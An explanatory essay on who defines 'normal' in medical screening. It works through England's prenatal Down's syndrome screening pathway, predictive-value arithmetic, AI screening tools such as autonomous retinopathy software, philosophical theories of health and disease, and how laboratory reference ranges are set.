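# Who decides what counts as normal when AI screening systems set clinical defaults

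## From a measurement to a screening result

Medical screening tests people who have no symptoms to find those who should have a diagnostic test. Health services screen newborns for hearing loss, women for breast and cervical cancer, people with diabetes for eye disease, and pregnant women for chromosomal conditions in the fetus. Screening systems generally take a measurement or an image, compare it with results from some group of people, turn the comparison into a score, and apply a cutoff. People on one side of the cutoff count as normal or "low risk", and the rest go on to a further step. Laboratory tables and risk formulas have done the scoring for decades, and machine-learning software now does it too, in some clinics without a doctor looking at the image. With any of these methods, someone has decided in advance what counts as normal and what happens after each result.

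The National School of Healthcare Science, an NHS training body, teaches clinicians using the case of a couple in England whose first screening result gives a 1 in 20 chance that their baby has Down's syndrome. The figure comes from the combined test, which uses the mother's age, the levels of two substances in her blood (the hormone free beta-hCG and the protein PAPP-A) and an ultrasound measurement of the fluid at the back of the baby's neck (the nuchal translucency).

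A raw blood level means little by itself, because levels vary with the week of pregnancy and with the woman's weight, ethnicity, diabetes and smoking. The laboratory corrects for these and expresses each level as a multiple of the median for comparable pregnancies, so a value of 1.0 is the median. The NHS handbook for screening staff, *Screening for Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome* (2025), sets out the procedure. *Antenatal screening for chromosomal abnormalities* (Kagan, Sonek and Kozlowski, 2022) gives a median nuchal translucency of 2.0 mm when the chromosomes are normal, with both blood markers, free beta-hCG and PAPP-A, at 1.0. With Down's syndrome, nuchal translucency is typically 3.4 mm, free beta-hCG is double the normal median and PAPP-A is half of it.

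Software then turns the measurements into a chance. It starts from the prior chance for the woman's age, which the NHS puts at 1 in 900 at thirty and 1 in 100 at forty. It then multiplies the odds by a factor that expresses how much more common her measurements are in affected pregnancies than in unaffected ones. As a rough illustration, a woman of thirty reaches a chance of 1 in 20 only if the factor is about 47, while a woman of forty reaches the same chance with a factor of about five.

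The next step is to label the result. *Fetal anomaly screening standards valid for data collected from 1 April 2026* puts England's cut-off at 1 in 150. Any result from 1 in 2 to 1 in 150 is "higher chance", and any smaller chance is "lower chance". The couple's 1 in 20 is well inside the higher-chance group, so the maternity service must offer an appointment. The standards expect at least 97% of women with higher-chance results to attend one within three working days. At the appointment, the woman can choose a second screening test, a diagnostic test or no further testing. The couple in the teaching case chose the second screening test, which also gave a higher-chance result.

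By contrast, a woman whose result is 1 in 151 is labelled "lower chance". In the NHS flowchart, *Text summary of options after higher chance screening result* (2025), she has reached the "end of pathway" and is offered no more tests. Yet her baby's chance of having the condition is less than 0.005 of a percentage point below that of a baby at 1 in 150.

### The prenatal pathway

The World Health Organization's European office, in *Screening programmes* (2020), compares screening to a sieve that separates people who probably have a condition from people who probably do not, but never with certainty. Diagnosis establishes whether a given person has the condition. Most screening programmes aim to allow early treatment. Antenatal screening for chromosomal conditions is unusual in that one of its stated aims is to inform parents' decision about whether to continue or end a pregnancy.

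The English programme screens for three conditions that differ greatly in severity, each caused by an extra copy of a chromosome. The NHS tells women in its information page, *Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome* (2025), that everyone with Down's syndrome has some level of learning disability, that most live into their sixties or longer, and that most say they enjoy their lives. About 13% of babies born alive with Edwards' syndrome live past their first birthday, as do about 11% of those born alive with Patau's syndrome.

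The combined test takes place at roughly 11 to 14 weeks. Women who come later can have the quadruple test, which uses four blood markers, covers Down's syndrome only and is less accurate. After a higher-chance result from either test, the NHS offers a cell-free DNA test, commonly known as NIPT (non-invasive prenatal testing). The mother's blood carries fragments of DNA from the placenta, and an excess of fragments from chromosome 21 suggests Down's syndrome. NIPT became part of the standard pathway in England on 1 April 2026, according to the update notes to *Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome: options after a higher chance screening result* (2026). Kagan and colleagues describe how the Netherlands uses it as a first test for everyone, while in Germany any pregnant woman can request it but the authorities do not recommend it as routine.

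NIPT also sorts a score using cutoffs, though it can look like a direct reading of the baby's genes. In *Result of Prospective Validation of the Trisomy Test®*, the laboratory calculated how many standard deviations the amount of DNA from each chromosome was from the expected amount. It reported scores below 2.5 as low risk and scores above 4 as high risk, and treated scores in between as failed tests. The NHS gives women the result as "higher chance" or "lower chance", or occasionally as no result.

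A definite answer requires cells from the pregnancy. In chorionic villus sampling, usually at 11 to 14 weeks, a doctor takes a little tissue from the placenta through a fine needle. In amniocentesis, usually after 15 weeks, the doctor uses a needle to draw fluid from around the baby. In its leaflet for women with a higher-chance result, the NHS warns that about 1 woman in 200 miscarries because of the procedure. Placental cells occasionally differ from the baby's, so if the scan showed nothing relevant, the NHS recommends waiting for the second, slower result from villus sampling before deciding whether to end the pregnancy. After a confirmed diagnosis, the woman decides whether to continue the pregnancy. A woman may also have any of these tests purely for information.

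### What a positive result means

A screening test gives a false positive when it flags an unaffected person and a false negative when it misses an affected one. Sensitivity is the share of affected people the test flags. Specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag, so a specificity of 97% means a false-positive rate of 3%.

Both of these describe the test, but a woman whose test has flagged her pregnancy wants to know how likely her baby is to have the condition. That probability is the positive predictive value, which is the number of true positives divided by the number of all positives.

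The two can differ greatly. Suppose 100,000 pregnant women take a test with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate, and 200 of the pregnancies are affected.

| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 2,994 | 3,174 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 96,806 | 96,826 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Of the 3,174 flagged pregnancies, 180 are affected, or about 1 in 18. Anyone who takes "90% sensitive" to mean that a positive result carries a 90% chance of the condition overestimates that chance by a factor of sixteen. The chance is so much lower because most pregnancies are unaffected, and 3% of 99,800 is much more than 90% of 200. A negative result is far more trustworthy, since only about 1 in 4,800 unflagged pregnancies is affected, but 20 women with affected pregnancies still receive one.

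How common the condition is among the people tested (the base rate, or prevalence) therefore matters as much as the quality of the test. If 1,000 of the 100,000 pregnancies were affected, roughly the chance at age forty, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 900 true positives and 2,970 false positives, so nearly 1 in 4 flagged pregnancies would be affected. The same test can thus do well in one population and give misleading results in another.

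The illustrative figures are close to real ones. Kagan and colleagues cite a study of about 110,000 pregnancies in which the combined test detected 92.1% of Down's syndrome cases at a false-positive rate of 4.6%. They also cite European registry data showing Down's syndrome in 25.1 of every 10,000, counting live births, stillbirths and terminations. The NHS tells women that about 3 in 100 first results are higher chance, and that most women who get such a result will have a baby without any of the conditions.

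The same arithmetic shows why a second screening test comes between the first result and an invasive diagnostic procedure. If all 3,174 flagged women went straight to the procedure, a miscarriage rate of 1 in 200 would mean about 15 losses among the 2,994 unaffected pregnancies. Kagan and colleagues report that cell-free DNA testing has a detection rate of 99.7% for Down's syndrome and a false-positive rate of 0.04%. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, only one or two of those 2,994 women would get a second false alarm. The NHS is more cautious, telling women who take it as a second test that at least 90% of higher-chance results for Down's syndrome are correct. If all 100,000 women took the cell-free DNA test first, it would flag about 199 affected and 40 unaffected pregnancies, so roughly one positive in six would be false.

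### Four points of choice

At four points on this route somebody has to choose, and the measurements do not make the choice for them.

"Half the median" depends on which comparison group the median comes from. The NHS lets each laboratory set some of the software's variables to suit its chemical reagents and local population, and the corrections for ethnicity, weight and smoking place every woman in a subgroup. Rules define these subgroups. For example, a woman counts as a smoker if she smoked tobacco in the two weeks before the blood test, and as a non-smoker if she only vapes. "Normal" here means typical of a group that somebody chose, which is different from healthy.

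The threshold also varies. The Madrid hospital in *Comparison of four different analyzers for prenatal trisomy 21 risk* (2025) used 1 in 270. Leaving aside differences in how the two services compute risk, a woman with a result of 1 in 200 is "high risk" in Madrid and "lower chance" in London. The number of labels varies as well. In *A Retrospective Analysis Of Different Contingent Screening Models For Fetal Down Syndrome*, researchers in southwestern China sorted women into high, intermediate and low risk, with thresholds at 1 in 270 and 1 in 1,000. About 3.4% of the women who had the combined test there fell into the intermediate group, a category England does not use. Moving a threshold always reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

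Screening services also decide what follows automatically from a result. In England a lower-chance result leads to no further offer, and a woman who still wants a diagnostic test has to ask for one. Two services can agree that a result is alarming and still respond differently. The Madrid hospital would have recommended a diagnostic procedure at once for a result above 1 in 10, while the NHS responds to a result of 1 in 10 or higher with an in-depth discussion of the options.

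The last is how the test is offered. The NHS lets women choose no screening, screening for all three conditions, for Down's syndrome only, or for Edwards' and Patau's syndromes only. At the second step, however, NIPT is offered only as a test for all three. The English standards set no target for how many women should complete the combined test or NIPT, citing personal informed choice. They set a minimum of 95% for the 20-week scan, which checks for physical conditions. Wording is part of the offer too. PHE Screening, which was then responsible for the guidance, announced in *National fetal anomaly screening guidance updated* (2018) that its handbooks would use "chance" instead of "risk" throughout. The numbers did not change, but telling a woman that her baby has a "high risk" of Down's syndrome also conveys a judgement.

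### What AI changes

AI systems involve the same four choices but make them harder to see. With the combined test, a clinician can see from the report which measurement raised the score. A deep-learning model scores an image using patterns it learned from labelled examples, and nobody wrote those patterns down. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model to Screen for Trisomy 21* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built from the ultrasound images of 822 cases and controls. It distinguished affected from unaffected fetuses better than a model using nuchal translucency and the mother's age. The comparison group for such a model is whoever was in its training images.

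Someone must still choose the threshold that turns a score into a result, and one setting can affect a great many patients. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (2024) derived 1,100 different performances from a single model for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes causes, by changing only its thresholds. A clinic that buys such a system may never see these alternatives. IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, returns one of two messages, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). One refers the patient to an eye specialist, and the other reads "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". Each message gives the label and the next step together, without a probability. The manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics use the system, according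 to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

"Negative" in that message covers patients with mild disease. The software in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in a Tertiary Care Hospital* (2024), a study from Quebec, was meant to flag any retinopathy. An eye with mild disease could therefore be negative on the first system and positive on the second, with both working as intended.

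Prenatal care is at an earlier stage with AI. In *The inverted pyramid of care in modern-day obstetrics*, Magee, von Dadelszen and colleagues (2026) want antenatal care built around risk assessment in early pregnancy, and they list AI-assisted tools among the advances they anticipate. Most evidence on how women and clinicians respond to a prenatal result therefore comes from risk formulas and laboratory tests. That evidence should apply to AI where people are responding to the label and the step attached to it, since those can look the same whatever produced the score. It is much less useful for predicting the mistakes a learned model will make.

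## What "normal" means in medicine

Doctors use "normal" in at least four senses. It can mean common in some population, functioning as is typical of the species, good or desirable, or on the accepted side of an agreed cutoff. A median nuchal translucency of 2.0 mm shows what is common among fetuses without a chromosomal condition, but a woman who hears that her scan was "normal" usually also takes it to mean that her baby's body works as it should and that there is nothing to worry about.

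Something is often normal in one of the four senses but not in another. Red hair is uncommon but healthy, and tooth decay is a disease that most people get. Being short can make life harder than a mild allergy does, though only the allergy counts as a disease. Agreed cutoffs also change. A 1971 medical textbook gave 95 mm Hg as the highest normal diastolic blood pressure, while American guidelines since 2017 have diagnosed hypertension from 80. Most of these examples come from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. Much of the later debate responds to his 1977 paper, *Health as a Theoretical Concept*.

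The physician Edmond Murphy drew up the classic list of seven meanings of "normal" in *The Logic of Medicine* (1976) and proposed a clearer word for each. Boorse (2022) reproduces the list in *The Meaning of Clinical Normality*. The last column, added here, gives the nearest of the four senses for each meaning.

| Murphy's meaning | His preferred word | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|
| Having a bell-shaped distribution | Gaussian | Common |
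| Most representative of its class | Average, median, modal | Common |
| Commonly encountered in its class | Habitual, ordinary | Common |
| Most suited to survival and reproduction | Optimal, "fittest" | Function |
| Carrying no penalty | Innocuous, harmless | Good |
| Commonly aspired to | Conventional | Convention |
| Most perfect of its class | Ideal | Good |

Boorse complains that Murphy left out the one distinctively medical meaning of "normal", which is "not pathological". Murphy's "fittest" comes close, but a heart can work normally without being the best heart available.

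An argument can shift between several of these senses without anyone noticing. Suppose a fetus has a measurement outside the range found in most unaffected pregnancies. Someone might conclude that the measurement is abnormal, so the fetus is abnormal, so something has gone wrong that ought to have been prevented. This reasoning moves from frequency to function to value. The first step requires evidence that the unusual measurement goes with a malfunction, but in the worked example of the combined test, about 17 of every 18 flagged pregnancies were unaffected. Moving from function to value requires a judgement, which no measurement can provide, about which lives or conditions are bad.

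The philosopher Ian Hacking blamed the word "normal" itself for "whispering in your ear that what is normal is also all right". Boorse disagrees. He thinks "normal" always means typical in some way, and that listeners add the value judgement from context. "Temperatures are abnormally high" means the same in Miami in August as in northern Minnesota in January, though it is bad news in Miami and good news in Minnesota. Coin collectors likewise hear "common" as "worthless", though the word doesn't mean that. Boorse is probably right about what "normal" means, but this makes little difference to a patient, because the assumption that typical is good is nearly always present in a clinic, and Boorse accepts that "normal" often conveys it.

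### Boorse's definition of health

Boorse starts from the medical axiom that health is the absence of disease. He uses "disease" very broadly, for broken bones, birth defects and gunshot wounds as well as infections, and in later work he prefers "pathological condition". His definition has four parts:

1. The reference class is a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design, which in practice means an age group of one sex of a species.
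2. A normal function of a part or process is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. A member of the class is healthy if every internal part is ready to carry out its normal functions when the usual occasion arises, and to do so with efficiency that is at least typical.
4. A disease is an internal state that brings any of these abilities below the typical level.

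The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a noise, because only pumping typically helps a person survive. Since function need only be "at least typical", a distance runner's unusual heart is healthy. Since it must also be "ready", a person with haemophilia has a disease even if he is never cut. The standard is what is typical of the species, so failing to clot is a disease, but failing to regrow a lost limb is not. Human bodies make insulin but not vitamin C, so a person with well-controlled diabetes still has a disease, while a person with scurvy is cured once he takes enough vitamin C.

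Boorse argues that none of this involves values. Whether kidneys help people survive is a causal question and how well most kidneys work is a statistical one, so a biologist can answer both without caring whether anyone survives. Boorse allows that biologists' interests play a part in choosing the goals, since the same behaviour also serves the survival of genes and species. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks use those goals.

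Boorse also separates disease from any decision to treat. Cowpox could save a person's life in a smallpox epidemic, and short sight could keep a man out of the infantry, but both remain diseases. Doctors also prescribe contraceptives to people who have no disease. If he is right, a diagnostic test can establish as fact that a fetus has a pathological condition without settling what anyone should do about it.

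### Who belongs in the comparison group

In *What is it to be healthy?* (2007), the philosopher of medicine Elselijn Kingma attacks the first part of the definition. She points out that choosing a different reference class would change which conditions count as diseases. If heavy drinkers were their own class, a damaged liver would be typical and therefore healthy. Boorse has to exclude that class, but he cannot justify this by saying that heavy drinkers have diseased livers, because the definition was supposed to tell us what disease is.

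Boorse's wording offers three possible grounds for choosing a class, and Kingma rejects each. Diseases occur in nature, so being "natural" in that sense doesn't rule them out. If "natural" means frequent, the test would include short-sighted people, who are very common, and exclude queen bees, which are rare but surely a proper class of bee. Being "uniform" doesn't rule out genetic syndromes, which doctors can recognise because people who have them resemble one another. If sharing a "design" means sharing something written in the genes, people with Down's syndrome qualify as a class just as males do.

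Kingma then imagines a rival theory that matches Boorse's except that it adds sexual orientation to age and sex as a basis for comparing people. Homosexuality is healthy on this rival theory but a disease on Boorse's, because it interferes with reproduction, though he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. She argues that no empirical fact favours one theory over the other, so the choice must rest on values.

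Kingma expected Boorse to reply much as he did in 1997 to critics who called his choice of biological goals a value judgement. He argued then that a builder who prefers wood to concrete makes an evaluative choice, but the concepts of wood and concrete are still free of values. By the same reasoning, medicine could have studied some other distinction, but it would not have been the one between health and disease. Boorse answered her himself in 2014, arguing that someone could define "mare" as an adult female mammal instead of an adult female horse, and that we reject the odd definition by looking at usage, without consulting our values.

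Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, defends Boorse's side but finds the mare argument weak. Knowing English is enough to tell us that mares are horses, but not whether short sight is a disease. If we consult doctors instead, their usage may already reflect their values. Werkhoven's better answer to the charge of circularity is that philosophers can test a theory of health against clear cases of illness, just as they test a theory of causation against clear cases of causes. Even if people first sorted conditions by what they disliked, the sorted conditions might share a feature that has nothing to do with dislike.

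That deals with the circularity, but it does not show that medicine uses Boorse's classes. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis in older women by comparing their bones with those of young adults, so a woman of eighty can have bones typical for her age and still have the disease. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (2022) concludes that his reference classes do not match medical usage for osteoporosis. According to *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024), physicians do use age and sex for children with low bone density, but they also adjust the class based on what they already know about health and disease.

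Prenatal screening makes a similar adjustment for a different reason. The combined test compares smokers with other smokers because smoking alters the blood markers used to estimate the chance of Down's syndrome. Boorse would have to exclude smokers as a reference class when defining health, just as he excludes heavy drinkers. A class that gives an accurate prediction may therefore be a poor standard of health. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* (2022) raises the same problem for designers of AI systems, using snoring as its example. Statistics can show how much snoring is usual, but not whether the comparison should be with young adults or with people who have obesity.

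Kingma does accept that once someone has chosen the reference classes, Boorse's definition separates health from disease on the facts alone.

### Is there one normal way to function?

Kingma doesn't challenge the idea of typical function, but Ron Amundson, a philosopher of biology, rejects it in *Against Normal Function* (2000). He argues that bodies develop flexibly and can reach a working arrangement in different ways. In 1942 the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described one example, a goat born without working forelegs. It learned to hop on its hind legs, and its bones and muscles grew to suit that way of moving.

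Amundson distinguishes how well a person does something from how she does it. A wheelchair user may cover a mile faster than someone on foot, and a signer may hold as full a conversation as a speaker. Medicine classes both as abnormal because of how they move or communicate, and then attributes their disadvantages to the abnormality. He thinks those disadvantages come from social judgements about which kinds of body are acceptable, and from stairs and telephones built for only some bodies.

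Boorse's concept of species design allows for variety where variety is typical, as with blood groups and eye colours. Otherwise, he says, human bodies are remarkably alike, and a doctor could not diagnose pancreatitis without assuming that the patient has a pancreas near the stomach. In his chapter of Ralston and Ho's *Philosophical Reflections on Disability* (2010), he adds that a person's capacities vary with the environment, but that this does not make dysfunction a matter of opinion. On his account, organs have their functions because of what they contribute to typical behaviour in standard environments.

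This reply works for parts of the body, since a wheelchair does not make damaged nerves carry signals. But Amundson is mainly concerned with the whole person, and Boorse's theory is compatible with much of his view there, because it allows that someone with a dysfunctional part can do as well as anyone else.

### Where typical ends

Most functions vary by degree, so a definition based on typical efficiency needs a cut-off. Boorse says disease begins when efficiency falls "more than a certain distance below the population mean", and that this distance "can only be conventionally chosen". He thinks the exact cut-off usually makes no practical difference, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

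The line between well and ill is much less clear for blood pressure, blood sugar and bone density, all widely screened, than it is for pancreatic cancer, because people shade gradually from one state to the other. Laboratories often define normal as the middle 95% of results from a healthy group, but Timbrell (2024) notes in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* that critics find no theory that makes 95% the best figure. In *Health and Functional Efficiency*, Hausman (2014) recasts Boorse's theory so that it relies mainly on comparisons of efficiency and uses statistics only to pick out the healthy level, though someone still has to choose that level.

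A small change in a cut-off can greatly change how many people qualify for treatment. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for children who were short for no known medical reason and at least 2.25 standard deviations below the mean height, which is about the shortest 1.2%. A cut-off of 2 standard deviations would have included about 2.3%, nearly twice as many children. The biology of growth gives no reason to prefer either cut-off.

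In a footnote, Boorse considers the suggestion that the amount of abnormality needed for disease varies between functions because of value judgements. He concedes that, if so, even his notion of health may be "value-laden in this minimal way", though he would rather say that doctors sometimes treat normal conditions. The concession is small for a theory of disease but matters more for a screening programme, because the choice of cut-off determines how people close to it are labelled.

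### Four rival accounts

The French physician and philosopher Georges Canguilhem thought it a mistake to try to separate the two meanings of "normal", the average and the ideal. They are always linked, he wrote, and it is more useful to ask why. His answer, developed from his 1943 medical thesis, is that living things set norms for themselves by seeking some conditions and avoiding others. A healthy organism can adopt new norms when its surroundings change, while a sick one still has a norm, but a narrower one that works only while conditions stay favourable. Someone with haemophilia, for example, may live well until he has an accident. On this view, a population average cannot show where an individual's illness begins, and doctors have to start from what the patient can no longer do.

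Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of mental health, proposed a compromise in 1992. He defined a disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*, in which some internal mechanism fails to do what evolution selected it to do and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis*, Wakefield (2014) disputes Boorse's view that dysfunction in a part of the body is enough for disorder. Boorse is willing to count trivial defects as disorders. In his reply to Wakefield, Boorse (2024) discusses his earlier remark that the medically ideal human being, free of all pathology, does not exist. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* (2018) reports the objection that, under the harm test, the same condition could be a disorder in one society and not in another.

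The social model of disability instead asks why some people cannot take part in ordinary life. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British campaigning group, answered in 1976 that "it is society which disables physically impaired people" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*). In this model, an impairment is a feature of the body or mind, and disability is what society adds through inaccessible buildings, prejudice and exclusion. The sociologist Mike Oliver named the model in 1983. Houtz and Mueller (2025), in *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, acknowledge that it does not fully explain conditions that bring pain or intense fatigue, though they add that exclusion makes these worse. They prefer to treat it as a way of directing attention to society, which is easier to defend than a complete theory.

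Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is "mere difference", comparable to being gay or female. She accepts that a disabled person may miss out on particular goods, as a man misses out on pregnancy, but denies that disability by itself makes a life worse overall. It can be good for one person and bad for another, depending on what else is in their lives. Her main evidence is that many disabled people say they value being disabled. One objection is that people get used to misfortune and lower their expectations. Barnes answers that the same reasoning would let us dismiss what members of any disadvantaged minority say about their own lives. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses such testimony outright, but it doesn't show how representative the testimony is.

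### Four cases

About nine in ten American adults have had decay in their permanent teeth, which seems to refute any statistical definition of disease. Boorse replies that normal function requires each part to work in its usual way, and that at any given spot on a tooth, most people have no decay. To cover damage that is universal and evenly spread, such as lung irritation from polluted air, he adds a clause that counts limitations caused by the environment as diseases. The clause seems ad hoc, and he admits that his theory can't accommodate a universal genetic disease. Tooth decay fits Wakefield's definition more easily, because it hurts and stops teeth from doing what they evolved to do. Canguilhem could point to the foods the sufferer can no longer eat. The social model and Barnes's theory add little, because few people face exclusion because of tooth decay.

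Two very short children may be the same height, one because she lacks growth hormone and the other because her parents are short. On Boorse's account, the first has a disease and the second probably does not. He draws the same contrast between a strong man who can no longer lift a weight because of Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, and an ordinary man who never could. But he allows that, at the extreme, the line between normal shortness and dwarfism may depend only on the distribution of heights. Wakefield also separates the two children, because he counts nothing as a disorder without a failed mechanism, however unhappy the child is. The cause does not matter on the social model, since both children face the same high counters and teasing. Canguilhem would ask what each child can do and how well each copes with change, and Barnes would deny that small size alone makes either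 life worse.

Hereditary deafness was unusually common on Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts, in the nineteenth century. About 1 in 155 islanders was born deaf, compared with roughly 1 in 5,700 people in the United States as a whole, and in the town of Chilmark the figure was 1 in 25. The anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce found, in *Everyone Here Spoke Sign Language* (1985), that hearing islanders signed too, and that deaf islanders married, worked and took part in town affairs much as their neighbours did. Her account relies heavily on the memories of elderly hearing people, who may have remembered the past as kinder than it was. Even so, the deaf islanders' ordinary lives are hard to explain without the shared language.

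For the social model this is almost a natural experiment, in which the impairment stayed the same and most of the disability disappeared. Amundson could say that islanders communicated just as well in a different way, and Barnes would see deafness there as a difference with some local disadvantages, such as not hearing a shouted warning at sea. Boorse's verdict does not change, because he compares the deaf islanders' ears with what human ears typically do. Wakefield agrees that there was a dysfunction, but the harm may have been slight by the island's standards, so he might have to say that the same deafness was a disorder in Boston but not in Chilmark. Canguilhem's theory can support either conclusion, because deaf islanders lived by norms that suited the place, but those who left for towns where nobody signed would have had much less freedom.

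Boorse would count Down's syndrome as pathological because the extra chromosome impairs the body's functions, including learning and, in roughly half of babies, the heart. Kingma would ask why people with Down's syndrome should not form their own reference class, within which their typical abilities would be normal. Paediatricians already use such a class to track growth. They plot these children on special charts, where a child who is very short compared with other children her age may be average for children with the syndrome. The charts help doctors spot an additional problem, such as an underactive thyroid, but doctors don't take them to show that the syndrome itself is healthy.

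In Down's syndrome, the heart defects easily pass both of Wakefield's tests. Whether the learning disability is harmful, and how harmful, depends on a society's standards. The social model focuses on schools, jobs and attitudes, but changing those will not repair heart defects. Canguilhem would ask how well each person can manage when circumstances change, which varies a great deal. Barnes limits her argument to physical disability, so applying it to Down's syndrome requires an argument about intellectual disability that her book does not give.

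Despite these disputes, none of the accounts treats rarity as disease. Boorse and Wakefield both require a dysfunction, and the social model also needs some notion of impairment. Boorse argues that impairment, as the World Health Organization defines it, amounts to a detectable pathological condition. He adds that almost everyone is impaired by that definition, if only by a bruise or a wart, so impairment alone cannot pick out disabled people as a minority. Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded in social justice alone*, reports that philosophers of medicine have largely moved towards mixed theories of this kind.

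Boorse and Barnes disagree about almost everything else here, but both deny that an abnormal body is enough to show that a life is worse. Some of Boorse's critics object that a value-free concept of disease cannot tell doctors what to treat. Boorse would agree, since he never meant it to. Therefore, a health service that offers screening for Down's syndrome has to justify it by something other than the condition's abnormality, whichever of these theories its planners accept.

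## How reference ranges are built

A laboratory that reports a blood count has to print a lower and an upper limit beside it. Until the 1960s each laboratory worked out its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of people it regarded as normal. In 1969 two clinical chemists, Gräsbeck and Saris, proposed at a congress that the limits should come from properly selected healthy people, and they called the result a reference interval. Timbrell describes the procedure that grew out of their proposal.

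### Two limits from 120 people

The laboratory first writes down its criteria for a healthy person. It recruits people who resemble the patients it serves, asks about their medical history, and excludes anyone with a disease that could alter the result. It then tests everyone on the machine it will use for patients, because results can depend on the machine. Two manufacturers' tests for ferritin, a protein that reflects the body's iron stores, gave results that differed by 31% to 57% at the levels where doctors make decisions. If results differ by sex or age, the laboratory may set separate ranges. Finally, it ranks the results and sets the limits of the range at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

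In the standard guideline, the US-based Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute recommends at least 120 people in each group. With 120 results, 114 lie inside the range and three on each side, so only a few people's results determine each limit. Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja (2020), in *Reference range*, simulated one widely used formula and found that in about 46% of samples of 150 people, the range covered less than the intended 95% of the population. The shortfall is usually only about a percentage point. They recommend a wider "tolerance interval", which covers the intended 95% with a confidence level the laboratory chooses in advance.

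Finding 120 healthy volunteers is slow and expensive. A laboratory can instead take a range from the manufacturer or a published study and check it on 20 local people, adopting it if no more than two fall outside. This check is lenient, because a range that excludes 10% of healthy local people, twice the intended share, would still pass about two times in three.

### One healthy person in twenty

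Because a reference range covers the central 95% of results from healthy people, about one healthy person in twenty will get an "abnormal" result on any given test, however good the test is. The chance that a healthy person passes *n* independent tests is 0.95ⁿ. That is 60% for ten tests and 36% for twenty, so a healthy person who has twenty tests has about a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result. The true figure is lower because real tests overlap (haemoglobin and the red cell count, for example, tend to rise and fall together). Even so, a doctor who orders a large panel for a healthy patient should expect one or two abnormal results.

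Timbrell reports that Jørgensen and colleagues would use the central 99.9% instead. That would cut the chance of a false alarm in ten tests from 40% to 1%. Timbrell prefers 95%, partly because a range as wide as 99.9% depends much more on how well the laboratory chose its sample. A group of 120 would probably contain nobody beyond the 99.9% limits, so it would provide little evidence of where those limits are.

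A result outside the range is also weak evidence of disease by itself. *Some statistical theory for interpreting reference distributions* (Alpay, Higgins and Desai, 2024) points out that the range is based only on results from healthy people. The probability that a patient is ill also depends on how common the illness is and on what results ill people get. If ill and healthy people had the same distribution of results, even the most extreme value would be uninformative. A result in the middle of the range can also come from someone who is ill. Liver failure lowers the level of urea in the blood and kidney failure raises it, so a patient with both may have a typical result.

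### Who counts as healthy

The guideline leaves the definition of "healthy" to the laboratory and describes health as "a relative condition lacking a universal definition". Kingma raised the same problem for Boorse's reference classes, but here the laboratory has to choose a definition before the blood samples arrive. *In the Era of Precision Medicine and Big Data, Who Is Normal?* (Manrai, Patel and Ioannidis, 2018) applies three definitions to data from the 2013–2014 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which examines a sample of the US population. For each definition, the paper calculates who would have an abnormally high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months.

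| Who counts as healthy | Share of the sample that qualifies | Share of everyone flagged on HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| People without common diseases such as diabetes, coronary heart disease or cancer | 62% | 12% |
| People who rate their own health as excellent | 16% | 16% |
| People aged 18 to 40 | 35% | 27% |

The upper limit for each healthy group was its 95th percentile, and anyone above the limit for at least one demographic subgroup was flagged. The age criterion has no health requirement but flags the most people, presumably because blood sugar tends to rise with age. Doctors also compare patients with young adults when they diagnose osteoporosis. If being "normal" required meeting all three criteria, only 5% of the sample would qualify.

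Manrai and his colleagues call all three definitions defensible. They suggest following people over time to see whether those flagged by one definition but not another become ill. That could show which limit predicts disease best, but it would replace the reference range with a limit based on outcomes.

Choosing whom to include in a reference group is harder for older people. More than 87% of Europeans aged 75 and over take prescription drugs, so a laboratory that excludes people on medication has few people of that age left. Edvardsson and Heenkenda (2025), in *Precision Medicine*, report that specialists have not agreed on how to assess health in the elderly. They describe a study of 568 older people in which those with well-treated chronic diseases had results much like those of about 3,000 healthy Nordic adults. Frail people had different results, such as lower albumin. For some tests,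 then, the usual criteria exclude people who could safely have been included.

A laboratory that split people into ever finer groups and set a separate range wherever it found a difference would often be responding to chance. Manrai and his colleagues simulated 300 subgroups, defined by race, age, sex and social position, with no true differences between them. Samples of 120 people still almost always produced at least one "significant" difference.

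### Neutrophil counts and the Duffy-null blood type

Reference ranges sometimes fail to account for real biological differences between people. Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight infection, and doctors commonly diagnose a shortage, neutropenia, when a count falls below 1,500 per microlitre of blood. Many healthy people have low counts all their lives because they are "Duffy-null". A single change in their DNA leaves their red blood cells without a protein called the Duffy antigen, and its absence partly protects them against one form of malaria. In West Africa 80–100% of people are Duffy-null, compared with under 1% of people of European or East Asian ancestry. In *Medical haematology trial eligibility and the Duffy null‐associated neutrophil count*, Tsiamita, Aiken and colleagues (2025) report that Duffy-null people have neutrophil counts 30–40% lower than other people's, with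 no greater risk of infection.

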